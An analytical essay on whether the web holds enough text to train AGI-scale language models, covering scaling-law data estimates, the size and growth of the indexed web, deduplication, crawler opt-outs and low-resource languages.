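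dynomight started from the error itself and estimated that near-perfect prediction would take 1,000 trillion tokens or more. The returns diminish quickly on the way there. With 10 trillion tokens, the removable error could fall to about 40% of what the best models had in early 2023, and with 500 trillion to about 13%. In other words, fifty times as much text removes about two-thirds of what is left.

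A child who hears 20,000 words a day hears about 100 million by the age of 14. GPT-3 was trained on more than 2,000 times as many, which Cotra puts at about 3,000 years of reading. Children are the best evidence that general intelligence can develop from very little text. Epoch AI's summary puts the brain's operations from birth to the age of 32 at around 10²⁷ FLOP. A language model trained with that much compute under the square-root rule would use 58 trillion tokens, several hundred thousand times what the child hears by 14.

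Children also see, touch things, try things out and get answers to their questions, and they start with a brain that evolution has already shaped. So their example shows that the Chinchilla law describes one way of learning, not a law of intelligence, but it doesn't show a developer how to do better. Cotra thought it fairly unlikely that researchers would hand-design an algorithm that learned as efficiently as a person. She expected efficient learning to emerge, if at all, in a model that had itself needed an enormous amount of training.

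| Estimate | Tokens | Relative to GPT-3's data | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A child aged 14 | about 130 million | 0.0004 times | AI can learn as efficiently as a person |
| Hage's model, 2020 law | 15 trillion | 52 times | Extra compute should mostly go into model size |
| Cotra, shortest horizon | 650 trillion | 2,200 times | A brain-sized model can learn from text one token at a time |
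| dynomight | 1,000 trillion or more | 3,300 times or more | AGI needs near-perfect prediction |
| Hage's model, 2022 law | 1,500 trillion | 5,000 times | Human level means half GPT-3's error |

The last three agree to within a factor of about two, but this is only limited reassurance because they all extend trends from small models to vastly larger ones, and none includes a measurement of how much prediction skill AGI requires.

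The steps of a training run must happen one after another, and Epoch AI estimates that delays in current hardware would therefore cap a run at between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP. A model trained at that cap would need about 3,200 to 18,000 trillion tokens. Hage's model falls below the cap, but most of Cotra's scenarios exceed it.

### How far the scaling law can stretch

Even with the right compute figure, the data figure would be uncertain. Chinchilla's training run took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, so applying the law to Hage's model means extrapolating it more than a millionfold. Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable runs at large scale, and they saw signs that the best model size grows more slowly at high compute than their formula predicts. If that continues, the amount of data required will grow faster than the square root of compute. An exponent of 0.54 instead of 0.50 would raise the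 data requirement for Hage's model by another factor of 1.8.

Hoffmann and colleagues gave a very narrow range for the exponent from their third method, 0.542 to 0.543. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reconstructed part of their data and disputed both the fit and its confidence intervals.

Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found a deeper problem with the Chinchilla formula, which adds the error from too few parameters to the error from too little data as though they were independent. In hundreds of training runs, the Meta team found that increasing parameters and data together helps more than the formula predicts. The formula works well for ordinary combinations of the two but is wrong by several per cent when a model is very large or very small for its data. The team added one exponent to account for the interaction, which reduced the average error in predicting its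 own largest runs from 5.2% to 0.7%.

A few per cent has a large effect on the best ratio of tokens to parameters. At the compute levels of today's largest models, the ratios from the two formulas differ by up to a factor of 100. For a fixed compute budget, the amount of data changes with the square root of the ratio, so the amount of text a developer should use differs by up to a factor of ten. That is about the size of the gap between supply and demand in Hage's forecast for 2038. The failure under the 2022 law is therefore likely but not certain, while the result under the 2020 law depends on an exponent that later work has largely explained away.

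The laws also account for the number of tokens but not their content. As dynomight points out, a model trained on garbage can get very good at predicting garbage. Developers find that careful filtering improves their models, but they have no general theory for calculating how many tokens of ordinary web text one token of good text is worth.

### Whether any amount of text is enough

All of these estimates assume that a model which predicts text well enough will be generally intelligent. Hage quotes George Hotz, a programmer and entrepreneur, rejecting this assumption on the Lex Fridman Podcast. Hotz said that the goal of predicting the next piece of text is "not the loss function of general intelligence", and he objected that GPT models have no long-term memory. If he is right, no number of tokens would be enough to produce AGI, however quickly the web grows.

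Hage replied that inexperienced engineers undervalue simplicity, which doesn't answer the objection. A stronger reply is Gwern's argument that a model couldn't predict every text as well as a person without whatever understanding the person uses. But Gwern admitted that this argument had never fully convinced him. It shows what a perfect predictor would have to know, but not that training would ever produce one. A model might keep learning facts and turns of phrase, each of which lowers its error slightly, without learning to reason. Or its design might make its performance level off, whatever text it is trained on.

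These forecasters had little evidence to settle the matter when they wrote. dynomight compared models' prediction error with their scores on a broad collection of reasoning tasks, and the scores seemed to rise steeply once the error became small enough. He based this curve on three models and emphatically warned readers not to trust it.

A middle position is that pretraining on web text is necessary but is only part of the training. Cotra sketched how a developer might automate customer service: train a model to predict web text, train it further on transcripts of real calls, let it answer new calls, and keep improving it using people's ratings of its answers. Only the first step needs text in bulk, and the resulting model has to write sensible English but doesn't have to predict text as well as a person. If AGI is developed this way, the pretraining data it needs could be well below the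 1,500 trillion tokens of Hage's model, and the later steps would need data that people don't publish on the web.

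## Estimating how much text exists and how much of it can be used

Under the 2022 scaling law, the model in Hage's forecast would need about 1,500 trillion tokens. The main estimate of how many exist comes from the much revised 2024 version of a 2022 study by Villalobos and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI. They estimated that the indexed web, meaning the pages that search engines list, contains 510 trillion tokens of text. After removing poor text and allowing for training on the rest several times, they arrived at an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion.

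The effective stock is 1,000 times GPT-3's training data, which is far more than the reserve Hage assumed but only a fifth of what his model would need.

### Counting pages with pivot words

Google reports roughly how many pages match a search, which makes it possible to infer the size of its whole index. If a word appears on 1% of web pages, and Google finds 2.5 billion pages containing it, the index should hold about 250 billion pages:

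index size = number of results / share of pages containing the word.

Van den Bosch, Bogers and de Kunder published this method in 2016 and called the search terms pivot words. Villalobos and colleagues measured how often words occur in RefinedWeb, a large collection of cleaned web pages, and chose 100 words ranging from very common to rare. They looked up each word through Google's search interface for programmers. The 100 estimates had a median of 250 billion pages and a 95% interval of 100 billion to 1,200 billion.

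This interval shows how much the estimates from different words vary. It doesn't capture an error that affects every word in the same way. There is some evidence of such an error, because Google's ordinary search page reports only about half as many results for the same words. Van den Bosch and colleagues used those lower numbers and estimated an index of tens of billions of pages between 2006 and 2015. Villalobos and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the choice of interface, but a factor of two could explain all of it only if the earlier estimate had been about 125 billion pages.

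Other checks are more reassuring. Using samples from different years between 2013 and 2021, since word frequencies might have changed over time, moved the result by less than 10%. A 2024 article that Villalobos and colleagues cite puts Google's index at 400 billion documents, well within their interval.

### From pages to tokens

The average page in Common Crawl contains about 7,000 bytes of plain text. (The whole page is 10 to 20 times larger, because it also includes code and formatting.) At four bytes per token, the calculation is

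250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes × ¼ token per byte ≈ 437 trillion tokens.

The published median is 510 trillion tokens because it comes from a simulation that varies all three inputs. The difference from the simple calculation probably arises from the number of bytes per token, which ranges from 2 to 5. GPT-4's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, averages more than four characters per token on English web pages but only just over two on maths problems and Chinese poetry. Villalobos and colleagues gave each input a log-normal distribution, which is symmetrical when measured in ratios, so the middle of the range is about 3.2 bytes, not 4. Using 3.2 bytes per token gives about 550 trillion tokens, and the published figure lies between that and the result for 4 bytes.

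The same study gives several companion estimates:

| What it covers | Median, trillion tokens | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100 to 260 |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130 to 2,100 |
| Whole web, including closed platforms | 3,100 | 1,900 to 5,200 |
| Images, converted to text tokens | 300 | not given |
| Video, converted to text tokens | 1,350 | not given |

The Common Crawl figure uses the archive's 75 billion unique web addresses. The archive holds more than 250 billion pages, which happens to match the estimate for Google's index, but that total counts a page again each time the crawler revisits it.

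For the whole web, Villalobos and colleagues used user statistics for the major platforms to estimate that people uploaded 180 to 500 trillion tokens in 2024. They then estimated uploads in each earlier year from the number of internet users and added up the results. Although the inputs are rougher than those for the indexed web, the resulting interval is much narrower, probably because the model holds each user's output constant.

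The last two rows are relevant to Hage's suggestion that developers could train on images and video. Both assume about 30 tokens per image or second of video, a compromise between estimates of three and several hundred. The video figure seems to contain an error. People upload about a trillion seconds of video to YouTube each year, so ten years at 30 tokens a second would be 300 trillion tokens, not the 100 trillion in the study. Dividing by YouTube's 7% share of traffic gives about 4,300 trillion. If the useful content of a video is mostly speech, at four or five tokens a second, the total is closer to 600 trillion.

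### Text behind logins

Most of the difference between the indexed web and the whole web is text that search engines cannot reach, such as social media posts. Villalobos and colleagues estimated this text platform by platform. Facebook, for example, has about 3 billion users, who each month write on average one post of 60 tokens and five comments of 26 tokens each. The table compares their published totals with the results of multiplying their stated inputs.

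| Source | Published, trillion tokens a year | Recalculated from the stated inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 10 | 6.8 |
| Instagram | 0.8 | 0.3 to 0.6 |
| Twitter | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Reddit | 0.075 | 0.005 |
| Messages on Meta's apps | 165 | 258 |
| Email | 625 | 625 |

Some of the differences are only rounding. The Reddit figures differ by a factor of 15, so either the number of posts or the total must be wrong. For messages, Villalobos and colleagues multiplied the number of words by 0.8 to get tokens when they should have divided. For email, they assume that only one message in ten is unique. They compare the email figure with the accumulated stock on closed platforms, although the email figure covers a single year.

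Villalobos and colleagues estimated the total text on all platforms by dividing the accumulated text of each of four platforms by its share of web traffic. Facebook's 100 trillion tokens and 3.6% of traffic imply a total of 3,000 trillion, while Reddit's figures imply 140 trillion. The geometric mean of the four results is 760 trillion. Using the lower Reddit figure would cut this to about 370 trillion. Traffic is again a weak guide to how much text people write, and they expect these estimates to be right only to within a factor of ten.

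Private text could plausibly exceed the indexed web several times over. The estimate of the effective stock excludes it because training on it would gravely violate the privacy of people who never expected their text to be used this way, and would probably lead to lawsuits. Social media posts are also likely to be worse training material than web pages. And competing companies hold the text, so no single developer could use all of it.

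### Removing copies and poor text

Most of what a crawler collects is of little use for training. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes in detail how much is discarded. The developers began with 104 Common Crawl releases, up to the end of 2024.

| Stage | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Everything in the 104 releases | 252.6 billion |
| After filtering out spam, very short or repetitive pages, and other languages than English | 38.8 billion |
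| After removing exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removing near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removing repeated passages | 9.7 billion |

Two-thirds of the English documents that passed the filters were exact copies. Near-copies include articles that several sites publish with different headers or footers. The last step removed few whole documents but 14% of the remaining text, mostly menus and other boilerplate. The surviving text came to about 8.1 trillion tokens. Documents averaged some 3,800 bytes, roughly half the average for a raw page.

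The developers then used a small program to score the remaining documents for quality, and trained on only about a third of them. Another team might keep a different share, because researchers have no agreed measure of quality. Villalobos and colleagues consider one collection better than another of similar size if models trained on it perform better.

By this standard, they believe developers can use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without losing much performance. The evidence they cite doesn't fit this range well. Filtering removed about 30% of the text in one project, and the best model in another came from discarding half of the deduplicated text, which suggests keeping 50 to 70%. The 10% figure also comes from the second project, but it is a share of the original crawl, most of which earlier filters had already removed.

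Villalobos and colleagues then multiply the remaining text by 3 to 5, because experiments suggest that training on the same text several times can be as useful as having 3 to 5 times as much text. The two adjustments nearly cancel out. Keeping a fifth of 510 trillion tokens leaves about 100 trillion, and repetition raises that to between 300 and 500 trillion. The effective stock of 300 trillion therefore represents only about 60 to 100 trillion tokens of distinct text.

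The answer also depends heavily on what researchers consider usable. In 2022 the same team put the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens, assuming that about half of it had to come from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Later work showed that well-filtered web pages could do better than curated sources, and that repeating text during training did little harm. The estimate rose thirtyfold, mostly because of these two findings and not because people were writing more.

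The next table shows how much each input contributes to the uncertainty in the effective stock, treating every range as a 95% interval.

| Input | Range | Highest divided by lowest | Share of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages in Google's index | 100 to 1,200 billion | 12 | 67% |
| Share of text worth keeping | 10 to 40% | 4 | 21% |
| Bytes per token | 2 to 5 | 2.5 | 9% |
| Value of repetition | 3 to 5 times | 1.7 | 3% |
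| Text per page | 6,100 to 8,200 bytes | 1.3 | 1% |

A better way to measure the page count would improve the estimate more than perfect knowledge of everything else in the table.

### Checking the estimate against open collections

Several groups have published large collections drawn from Common Crawl, so we can test part of the estimate. About 45% of Common Crawl's pages are in English, so its 130 trillion tokens should include roughly 58 trillion in English. Keeping 10 to 40% of these would leave 6 to 23 trillion.

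Actual collections match this well. The Olmo developers had 8.1 trillion tokens before scoring for quality. FineWeb, another English collection, has more than 18.5 trillion, according to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026). *Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 24 trillion.

Part of the threefold difference between the smallest and the largest comes from how the teams handled copies. Hojel and colleagues removed exact copies across all 101 releases they used, but looked for near-copies only within each release, so an article whose footer changes between releases can appear in their data many times. The Olmo developers pooled the releases before looking for near-copies. Their resulting dataset amounts to 14% of the estimated English text in Common Crawl, close to the bottom of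 the range that Villalobos and colleagues use.

These collections cannot be used to test the step from Common Crawl to Google's index, a step that makes the estimate about four times larger. Slovakia offers some evidence, because its domain registry publishes a complete list of names. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, drew 10,000 of them at random and found 7,787 working sites. Only 2,010 of these, about a quarter, appeared in Common Crawl's releases for July to September 2026. So a great many sites lie outside any recent crawl, though the missing ones may well be small, and older releases would include some of them.

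Documents other than web pages add some text. The Olmo developers extracted 972 billion tokens from 101 million academic PDFs. That is about 9,600 tokens per document, compared with about 840 for a web page, so counting only web pages can leave out a good deal of long, careful writing.

The main problem to look for when comparing such totals is double counting, which can be noticed by checking exactly what each total counts. *RefinedGAW* (2026) describes an archive of German academic websites built from repeated crawls. The archive yielded 786 million documents, but only 111 million were distinct, so each text appeared about seven times on average. A total that adds up many crawls without checking for duplicates can be inflated to a similar degree.

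Training totals can mislead in the same way, because developers repeat their best material. The Olmo developers had 34 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and repeated them to get 152 billion tokens of training data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 23.8 trillion tokens of pretraining data for Reflection's new open model, but that total alone doesn't show how much distinct text the company had. The effective stock of 300 trillion tokens already includes repetition, so anyone who assumes that a model can train on it four times counts the benefit twice.

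### Sites that refuse AI crawlers

Site owners can ask crawlers to stay away by naming them in a file called robots.txt. Few did so for AI crawlers until mid-2023, when OpenAI announced the name of its own, GPTBot. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), a study by the Data Provenance Initiative, measured how quickly this changed across 14,000 web domains that supply three widely used training collections.

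In mid-2023, about 1% of the tokens in these collections came from domains that fully blocked at least one of the AI or archiving organisations in the audit. By April 2024 the share was 5 to 7%. Among the domains that supply the most text, it rose from under 3% to between 20 and 33%, and for news sites in this group it reached nearly 45%. Terms of service placed some restriction on 45 to 55% of all tokens, but Longpre and colleagues note that most crawlers ignore such terms.

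A domain counts in these figures if it blocks any one of the organisations, so each developer loses less than the total. Among the largest domains in one collection, restrictions on OpenAI covered 26% of tokens, while those on Meta covered 4%.

More recent surveys count websites, not tokens, and their results depend on which sites they include.

| Sites surveyed | Date | Share blocking or opting out |
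|---|---|---|
| Thousand most visited sites | Aug.–Sept. 2025 | 25% block GPTBot |
| Million most visited sites | Aug.–Sept. 2025 | 10.6% block GPTBot |
| 3,668 news outlets | 2025 | 34% block GPTBot |
| 3.4 million sites in five European countries | Oct. 2026 | 0.7 to 3.8%, depending on the country |
| 569 software and finance start-ups | Oct. 2026 | 3.2% block at least one training crawler |

The first three rows come from *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025), the fourth from Lawenda, and the last from *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026). Popular sites and publishers refuse AI crawlers much more often than ordinary sites, whose owners usually want people to find their sites.

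The European opt-out figures are probably too low, because Lawenda took the list of sites from Common Crawl, and sites that block Common Crawl's crawler rarely get onto it. In the random Slovak sample, 4.3% of sites opted out, compared with 2.9% on the list. Many owners never chose to opt out. One e-commerce platform's default setting produced 78% of the opt-outs on the Czech list. The platform appears to have introduced this default in August or September 2026, so one company's decision can remove thousands of sites from the supply within weeks.

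A loss of 5 to 7% would hardly affect the estimate of the total stock, because the number of pages is uncertain by a factor of twelve. The loss of good text is more serious. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 55% of news outlets with a record of accurate reporting blocked GPTBot, compared with 4% of those with a poor record. In a sample of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational pages, they also found that more than 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 came from domains that now block Common Crawl. Yet average quality has not fallen so far, as the share of FineWeb that scored as educational rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards.

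Blocking also affects new text more than old. Developers still have the copies they made before a site changed its rules, unless someone has had them deleted, but crawlers that obey the new rules can't collect anything the site publishes afterwards. Nothing technical forces a crawler to obey robots.txt, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite tests in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl all complied.

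### Languages with little text

Developers working in a particular language can run short of text even when the worldwide total looks ample. The Next Web's *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (2026) reported that Chinese experts increasingly see the lack of good Chinese text as a constraint comparable to the lack of advanced chips. Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content and English 49%, according to figures it quotes from the tracking firm W3Techs. Much Chinese writing is on apps such as WeChat and Douyin, whose owners do not share it with outside developers.

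The 1.3% figure exaggerates the shortage, because it appears to be a share of websites, not of text. HotAir's *Vanishing Archives, Faltering Algorithms* (2025) gives the same number explicitly as a share of websites, down from 4.3% in 2013. The gap between Chinese and English is smaller when measured in tokens. *CCNet* (2019) describes a cleaned Common Crawl release from February 2019 with 92 billion tokens of Chinese and 532 billion of English, a ratio of about one to six, compared with one to 38 for websites.

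The indexed web has roughly 100 trillion tokens of distinct, good text, so these ratios imply between 1 and 8 trillion tokens of Chinese. Even 8 trillion is only a third of the tokens Beam was pretrained on. Chinese developers can also train on English, so the shortage probably limits their models' general ability less than their knowledge of China and their Chinese writing.

Public text can also disappear. The HotAir article reports that China's Supreme People's Court posted 23 million rulings online in 2020 but only 3 million in 2023. The Chinese government has responded to the wider data shortage with a draft plan to build national datasets by 2028. The plan is unlikely to add much ordinary prose because it concentrates on industries such as manufacturing, energy and healthcare. CSET's *Implementation Plan* (2026), a translation of the draft, notes that it focuses particularly on data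 for robots and other systems that act in the physical world.

Most languages have much less text than Chinese. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) describes a collection of European Portuguese with 41 billion tokens, enough to train a model of about 2 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. For Somali, the three open sources combined in *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) held about 588 million tokens, and 14% of the documents were exact copies. Even with the copies included, the text would be enough for a model of only about 29 million parameters, less than a quarter the size of the smallest version of GPT-3.

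## Measuring how fast online text has grown

The faster online text grows, the sooner the web could supply the fivefold increase that Hage's model requires, but nobody measures that growth directly. Researchers have page counts for Google's index and Common Crawl, average page lengths, and records from a few large sites. All of these can change for reasons unrelated to how much people write.

### Google's index

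In the web's early years, the number of indexed pages grew about as fast as Moore's law, or faster. Van den Bosch, Bogers and de Kunder (2016), in *Estimating search engine index size variability*, list estimates of 200 million pages in 1997 and 11.5 billion in January 2005, a doubling about every 15 months. Other researchers later raised the estimate for 1998 from 320 million to 788 million, and starting from the higher figure gives a doubling time of about 21 months.

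Van den Bosch and colleagues estimated the size of Google's index every day from March 2006 to January 2015, using the hit counts for 28 pivot words. They found large swings and no upward trend, though they had thought they might see steady growth. The estimate peaked at 49.4 billion pages in December 2011, fell to 1.96 billion on one day in November 2014, and was back at 45.7 billion six weeks later. If the early growth had continued, the index would have reached between 600 billion and 3 trillion pages by then.

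The swings probably came from Google rather than the method, because the estimates from common and rare words rose and fell together. Of the 24 changes to its search system that Google announced in those years, 20 coincided with a jump in the estimate. The hit counts are themselves estimates. Google divides its index among many servers, and a search engine usually stops searching once it has found enough good results, then estimates how many more there are.

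This series is good evidence that the growth of the 1990s ended, but much weaker evidence against Hage's rate of doubling every five years. At that rate, the index would have become about 3.4 times larger over the period, and its large swings could have hidden part of that growth.

Villalobos and colleagues suggest three explanations for the lack of growth. One is that pages disappear about as fast as new ones appear.

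Another explanation is that Google limits its index to a size that suits its costs, and drops the least useful pages when it finds better ones. The jumps after system changes fit this explanation, and so does testimony from the US antitrust case against Google. In the transcript published as The Capitol Forum's *USA v Google* (2023), a lawyer asked a Google witness whether the index had held about 400 billion documents in 2020. He answered "maybe", and confirmed that the number had come down for a time. The size of the index is therefore a poor measure of the size of the web, since it can fall while people keep publishing pages.

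The remaining possibility is that the method misses growth outside the West, where most new internet users live. The pivot words came from a mainly English directory and included "basketball", "nfl" and "illini", so a surge of pages in Hindi or Indonesian would barely have affected the result. The missed growth could be large. English makes up about 45% of the web in Common Crawl, but only 20% by another estimate that Villalobos and colleagues cite. If the share had fallen from 45% to 20% over those nine years while the number of English pages stayed the same, the whole web would have grown by about 9% a year.

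Van den Bosch and colleagues add that some writing may have moved to places search engines cannot reach. That would slow the growth of the indexed web without slowing the growth of text overall, but developers could not easily use the unindexed text.

One Google statistic seems to contradict all this, but it counts the pages Google knows of, and Google explained that it had not indexed all of them. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Knows Of 130 Trillion Pages On The Web* (2016), the count rose from 30 trillion in March 2013 to 130 trillion in November 2016, which is growth of 49% a year, or a doubling every 21 months. This count can grow faster than the amount of text, because an online shop can generate millions of addresses from different combinations of size, colour and price without adding any text. If the index holds about 250 billion pages, that is about one for every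 500 addresses Google knew of in 2016.

The daily estimates continued on a website run by one of the researchers until Google made it too difficult to collect hit counts automatically. The last estimate, in de Kunder (2025), *The size of the World Wide Web (The Internet)*, was at least 3.98 billion pages on 15 January 2025. This is less than a tenth of the figure from ten years earlier and about a sixtieth of what Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 with a similar method. The web has not shrunk by 90%, so hit counts from Google's ordinary search page are probably now useless for estimating its size.

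### Common Crawl

Common Crawl publishes exact page counts, but they don't show a rising trend either. In its official statistics, the 2008–2009 crawl has 1.8 billion pages and the 2012 crawl has 3.8 billion. Crawls in 2016 ranged from 1.2 billion to 3.3 billion pages. According to Common Crawl's list of releases, the November 2026 crawl contains 2.2 billion pages, fewer than the 2009–2010 crawl.

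The size of a crawl depends on how many pages the crawler can find and fetch in the time available. Between 2013 and 2015, the search engine company blekko gave Common Crawl information on 22 billion pages, which its crawler used as starting points. Common Crawl's slides on its history describe later donations as too small to "feed" the crawler. Crawls shrank when blekko's donations stopped. They nearly doubled within about a month in autumn 2016, when Common Crawl became able to find enough new pages by itself, although the web did not double in that time.

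According to Common Crawl's post on measuring its coverage, the crawler also estimates how often each page changes, and it gradually reduces how often it visits pages that rarely change. So a page missing from the latest crawl may still be online and may already be in the archive.

The number of web addresses that no earlier crawl had visited is a better guide to growth. Common Crawl publishes these counts in notices such as *November 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025), those for May, June and August 2026, and older announcements.

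| Crawl | Pages | New addresses | New addresses as a share of pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | 2.45 billion | 850 million | 35% |
| January 2020 | 3.1 billion | 960 million | 31% |
| November 2025 | 2.29 billion | 636 million | 28% |
| May 2026 | 2.16 billion | 668 million | 31% |
| June 2026 | 2.10 billion | 479 million | 23% |
| August 2026 | 2.14 billion | 700 million | 33% |

The recent crawls found fewer new addresses than those around the start of 2020. Each adds about 620 million, so the archive gains about 7 billion a year from 12 crawls. That is about a tenth of the 75 billion unique addresses Villalobos and colleagues counted in 2024. If the yearly gain stays the same, the archive's percentage growth rate will fall as it gets larger.

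*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites Common Crawl's statistics as evidence that web data grows "roughly linearly" while computing power grows exponentially. This is a reasonable description of Common Crawl's archive, but the archive's growth is poor evidence of the web's growth. A crawler that fetches about 2 billion pages a month can't add more than 2 billion new addresses a month, so its archive would grow no faster than linearly even if the web doubled every year. An address that is new to the crawler may also lead to a page that has been online for a decade.

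Developers who depend on Common Crawl get text only as fast as it collects pages, so they would need a bigger crawler to benefit from faster growth of the web.

### Text per page

Even if the number of pages stays constant, the amount of text online can grow because pages get longer. Villalobos and colleagues found that the average page in Common Crawl had about 6,100 bytes of plain text in 2013 and 8,200 in 2021. At that growth rate, 3.8% a year, page length would double in about 19 years.

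Some of this increase may not be useful writing, because menus, cookie notices and lists of related articles count as plain text. The crawler's sources also changed during the period, so the 2021 pages may be of different types from the 2013 pages.

The increase may have stopped since then. The compressed plain-text files averaged about 3,200 bytes per page in the November 2025 crawl and 3,000 in the August 2026 crawl, though nine months is too short to establish a trend.

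Measuring whole pages, including the code that controls their appearance and behaviour, would give a much higher growth rate. Measured this way, the average page in Common Crawl grew from about 105,000 bytes in December 2019 to 191,000 in November 2026, or 9% a year. At that rate page size doubles in about eight years, but much of the growth is in web developers' code rather than in text.

### Wikipedia

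Some large sites publish records of their own growth, which avoid the problems of crawlers and search engines. English Wikipedia gained 181,607 articles in 2025, an increase of 2.62%. At that rate, the number of articles would double in nearly 27 years, according to Wikipedia's page on its own size. Editors created over 580,000 articles in 2006, the peak year, compared with about 200,000 a year recently, according to Wikipedia's statistics.

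Article counts understate the growth of the text, because editors also extend existing articles. An older version of Wikipedia's size page reports that they have added about the same amount every year since 2006, roughly a gigabyte when compressed. The latest totals are consistent with this. Editors added 4.32 gigabytes of uncompressed text in 2024, as an earlier copy of Wikipedia's statistics shows, and 4.42 gigabytes in 2025, an increase of only 2.4%. (These totals probably include formatting and references, and may include text that editors later deleted.)

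Wikipedia's text is therefore growing roughly linearly. After 20 equal yearly additions, the next one increases the total by at most 5%, and after 40, by at most 2.5%. According to a page on modelling Wikipedia's growth, additions may never stop, because there are new prize winners, products and scientific discoveries to write about every year. But if the number of these stays about the same each year, growth will stay linear.

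Wikipedia is a small and unusual part of the web. The English edition has about 5 billion words, roughly one eighty-thousandth of the number of tokens in the indexed web, and its editors reject articles on subjects they consider too obscure. Article counts can also rise without people writing much. The second-largest edition is in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, and bots created most of its 6.1 million articles, according to Wikipedia's overview of its sister projects.

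### Testing the shape of growth on Reddit

To see which kind of growth best fits a long record, Villalobos and colleagues used the number of posts that users submitted to Reddit each month. They fitted three curves:

- an exponential, *A* × e^(*gt*);
- an S-curve, *A* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *m*)));
- the product of the two, *A* × e^(*gt*) / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *m*))).

Here *t* is time, *A* sets the overall size, *g* is the exponential rate, *k* sets how steeply the S-curve rises, and *m* is the time when the S-curve reaches half its ceiling.

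They then plotted the data and the curves on both logarithmic and linear scales. On a logarithmic scale, each tenfold increase takes up the same height, so exponential growth is a straight line and slowing growth bends towards the horizontal. On a linear scale, each additional post takes up the same height, so linear growth is a straight line.

All three curves seemed to fit reasonably well on the logarithmic chart, but the linear chart showed clear differences in the later years. The exponential could not reproduce the slowdown in growth, and the S-curve levelled off completely while submissions were still rising. The product followed the recent data much better.

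Logarithmic charts make errors of this kind hard to see because they compress the most recent years. Suppose a chart covers a thousandfold increase and a curve is 30% too high in the final month. The error is about 4% of the chart's height on the logarithmic scale, but 30% on a linear scale that ends at the true value. Recent years matter most for a forecast, so a good fit on a logarithmic chart alone is not very reassuring.

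The product is a suitable model because its growth rate changes over time. The rate starts close to *g* + *k* and falls to *g* once the S-curve levels off. For example, Villalobos and colleagues set *k* to 0.15 in their model of how internet access spread. If *g* were 3%, a quantity would at first grow by about 18% a year and double in less than four years. Eventually, it would take 23 years to double.

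The test somewhat favours the product because it has more adjustable numbers. It becomes an ordinary S-curve when *g* is zero and an exponential when *m* is far enough in the past, so its best fit can never be worse than theirs. A stricter test would fit all three curves to the earlier years only and compare their predictions with the later data. Even then, the result would apply to one site, whose popularity has its own history, and to a count of posts, some of which are only links.

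Monthly posts also measure the text added each month rather than the total stock. If monthly posts rise linearly from zero, the stock grows with the square of time, by about 20% a year after ten years and 10% after twenty. Villalobos and colleagues describe Reddit's posts and comments as having grown close to linearly since 2011. The site's total text could therefore have grown by a large percentage each year for years, even as that percentage steadily fell.

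The amount of new text that people post can also fall. Programmers have posted far fewer questions on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site, since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. GitHub, where programmers store and share code, may be a counter-example, since its number of projects has kept growing quickly. But many projects are copies of others, and a count of projects doesn't measure how much new code or prose each one contains.

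### Pages that disappear

People also delete pages, let sites expire, and reorganise sites, which breaks old links. Researchers call this link rot. The studies that Villalobos and colleagues reviewed mostly found that between 2% and 16% of links break each year. At 2%, half of all links would still work after 34 years, and at 16%, after four.

Results from long-term studies fall within this range. Van den Bosch and colleagues describe one that followed pages about informetrics, the statistical study of information. As many as 40% of the original addresses had disappeared after five years, or about 10% a year. The Pew Research Center found in 2024 that 38% of a sample of pages from 2013 were gone ten years later, or about 5% a year.

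The net growth of the live web is

net growth = additions − losses.

If the web had 250 billion pages and lost 8% of them a year, people would have to publish 20 billion new pages annually just to keep the total constant. The index of a search engine that lists only live pages would then show no growth, even though people were publishing constantly.

An archive that kept everything would grow by the full 20 billion pages a year. After 12 and a half years it would hold 500 billion pages, twice as many as the live web. Link rot therefore reduces the supply less for a developer who has old copies than for one who starts crawling now. Counting broken links also overstates the loss of text, because some pages have only moved. A crawler that finds a moved page at its new address counts it as an addition, so the figure for additions can be too high as well.

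### The range of 0 to 10% a year

The table compares the series for which it is possible to state a rate or a clear pattern.

| Series | Years | Growth | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early estimates of indexed pages | 1997–2005 | Doubled every 15 to 21 months | A few separate estimates by different methods |
| Google's index | 2006–2015 | No trend | Depends on what Google chooses to list |
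| Addresses known to Google | 2013–2016 | 49% a year | Most addresses are not in the index |
| New addresses per Common Crawl release | 2019–2026 | Fell | Depends on the crawler's capacity |
| Plain text per page | 2013–2021 | 3.8% a year | Includes menus and notices |
| English Wikipedia articles | 2025 | 2.6% a year | A tiny, unusual part of the web |
| Posts on Reddit | 2011–2020 | Close to linear | One site; counts posts, not words |

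Villalobos and colleagues concluded that the number of tokens on the indexed web grows by between 0% and 10% a year. They treated the 24% growth of internet traffic in 2016 as an upper limit, but growth in the number of internet users, at 2 to 4% a year, suggested a much lower rate. The top of their range comes partly from link rot. If the index stays the same size while about 10% of links break each year, people must be adding about 10% a year. They rejected faster growth because it would require the average user to create many more pages each year, while measures such as tweets per user have stayed roughly constant.

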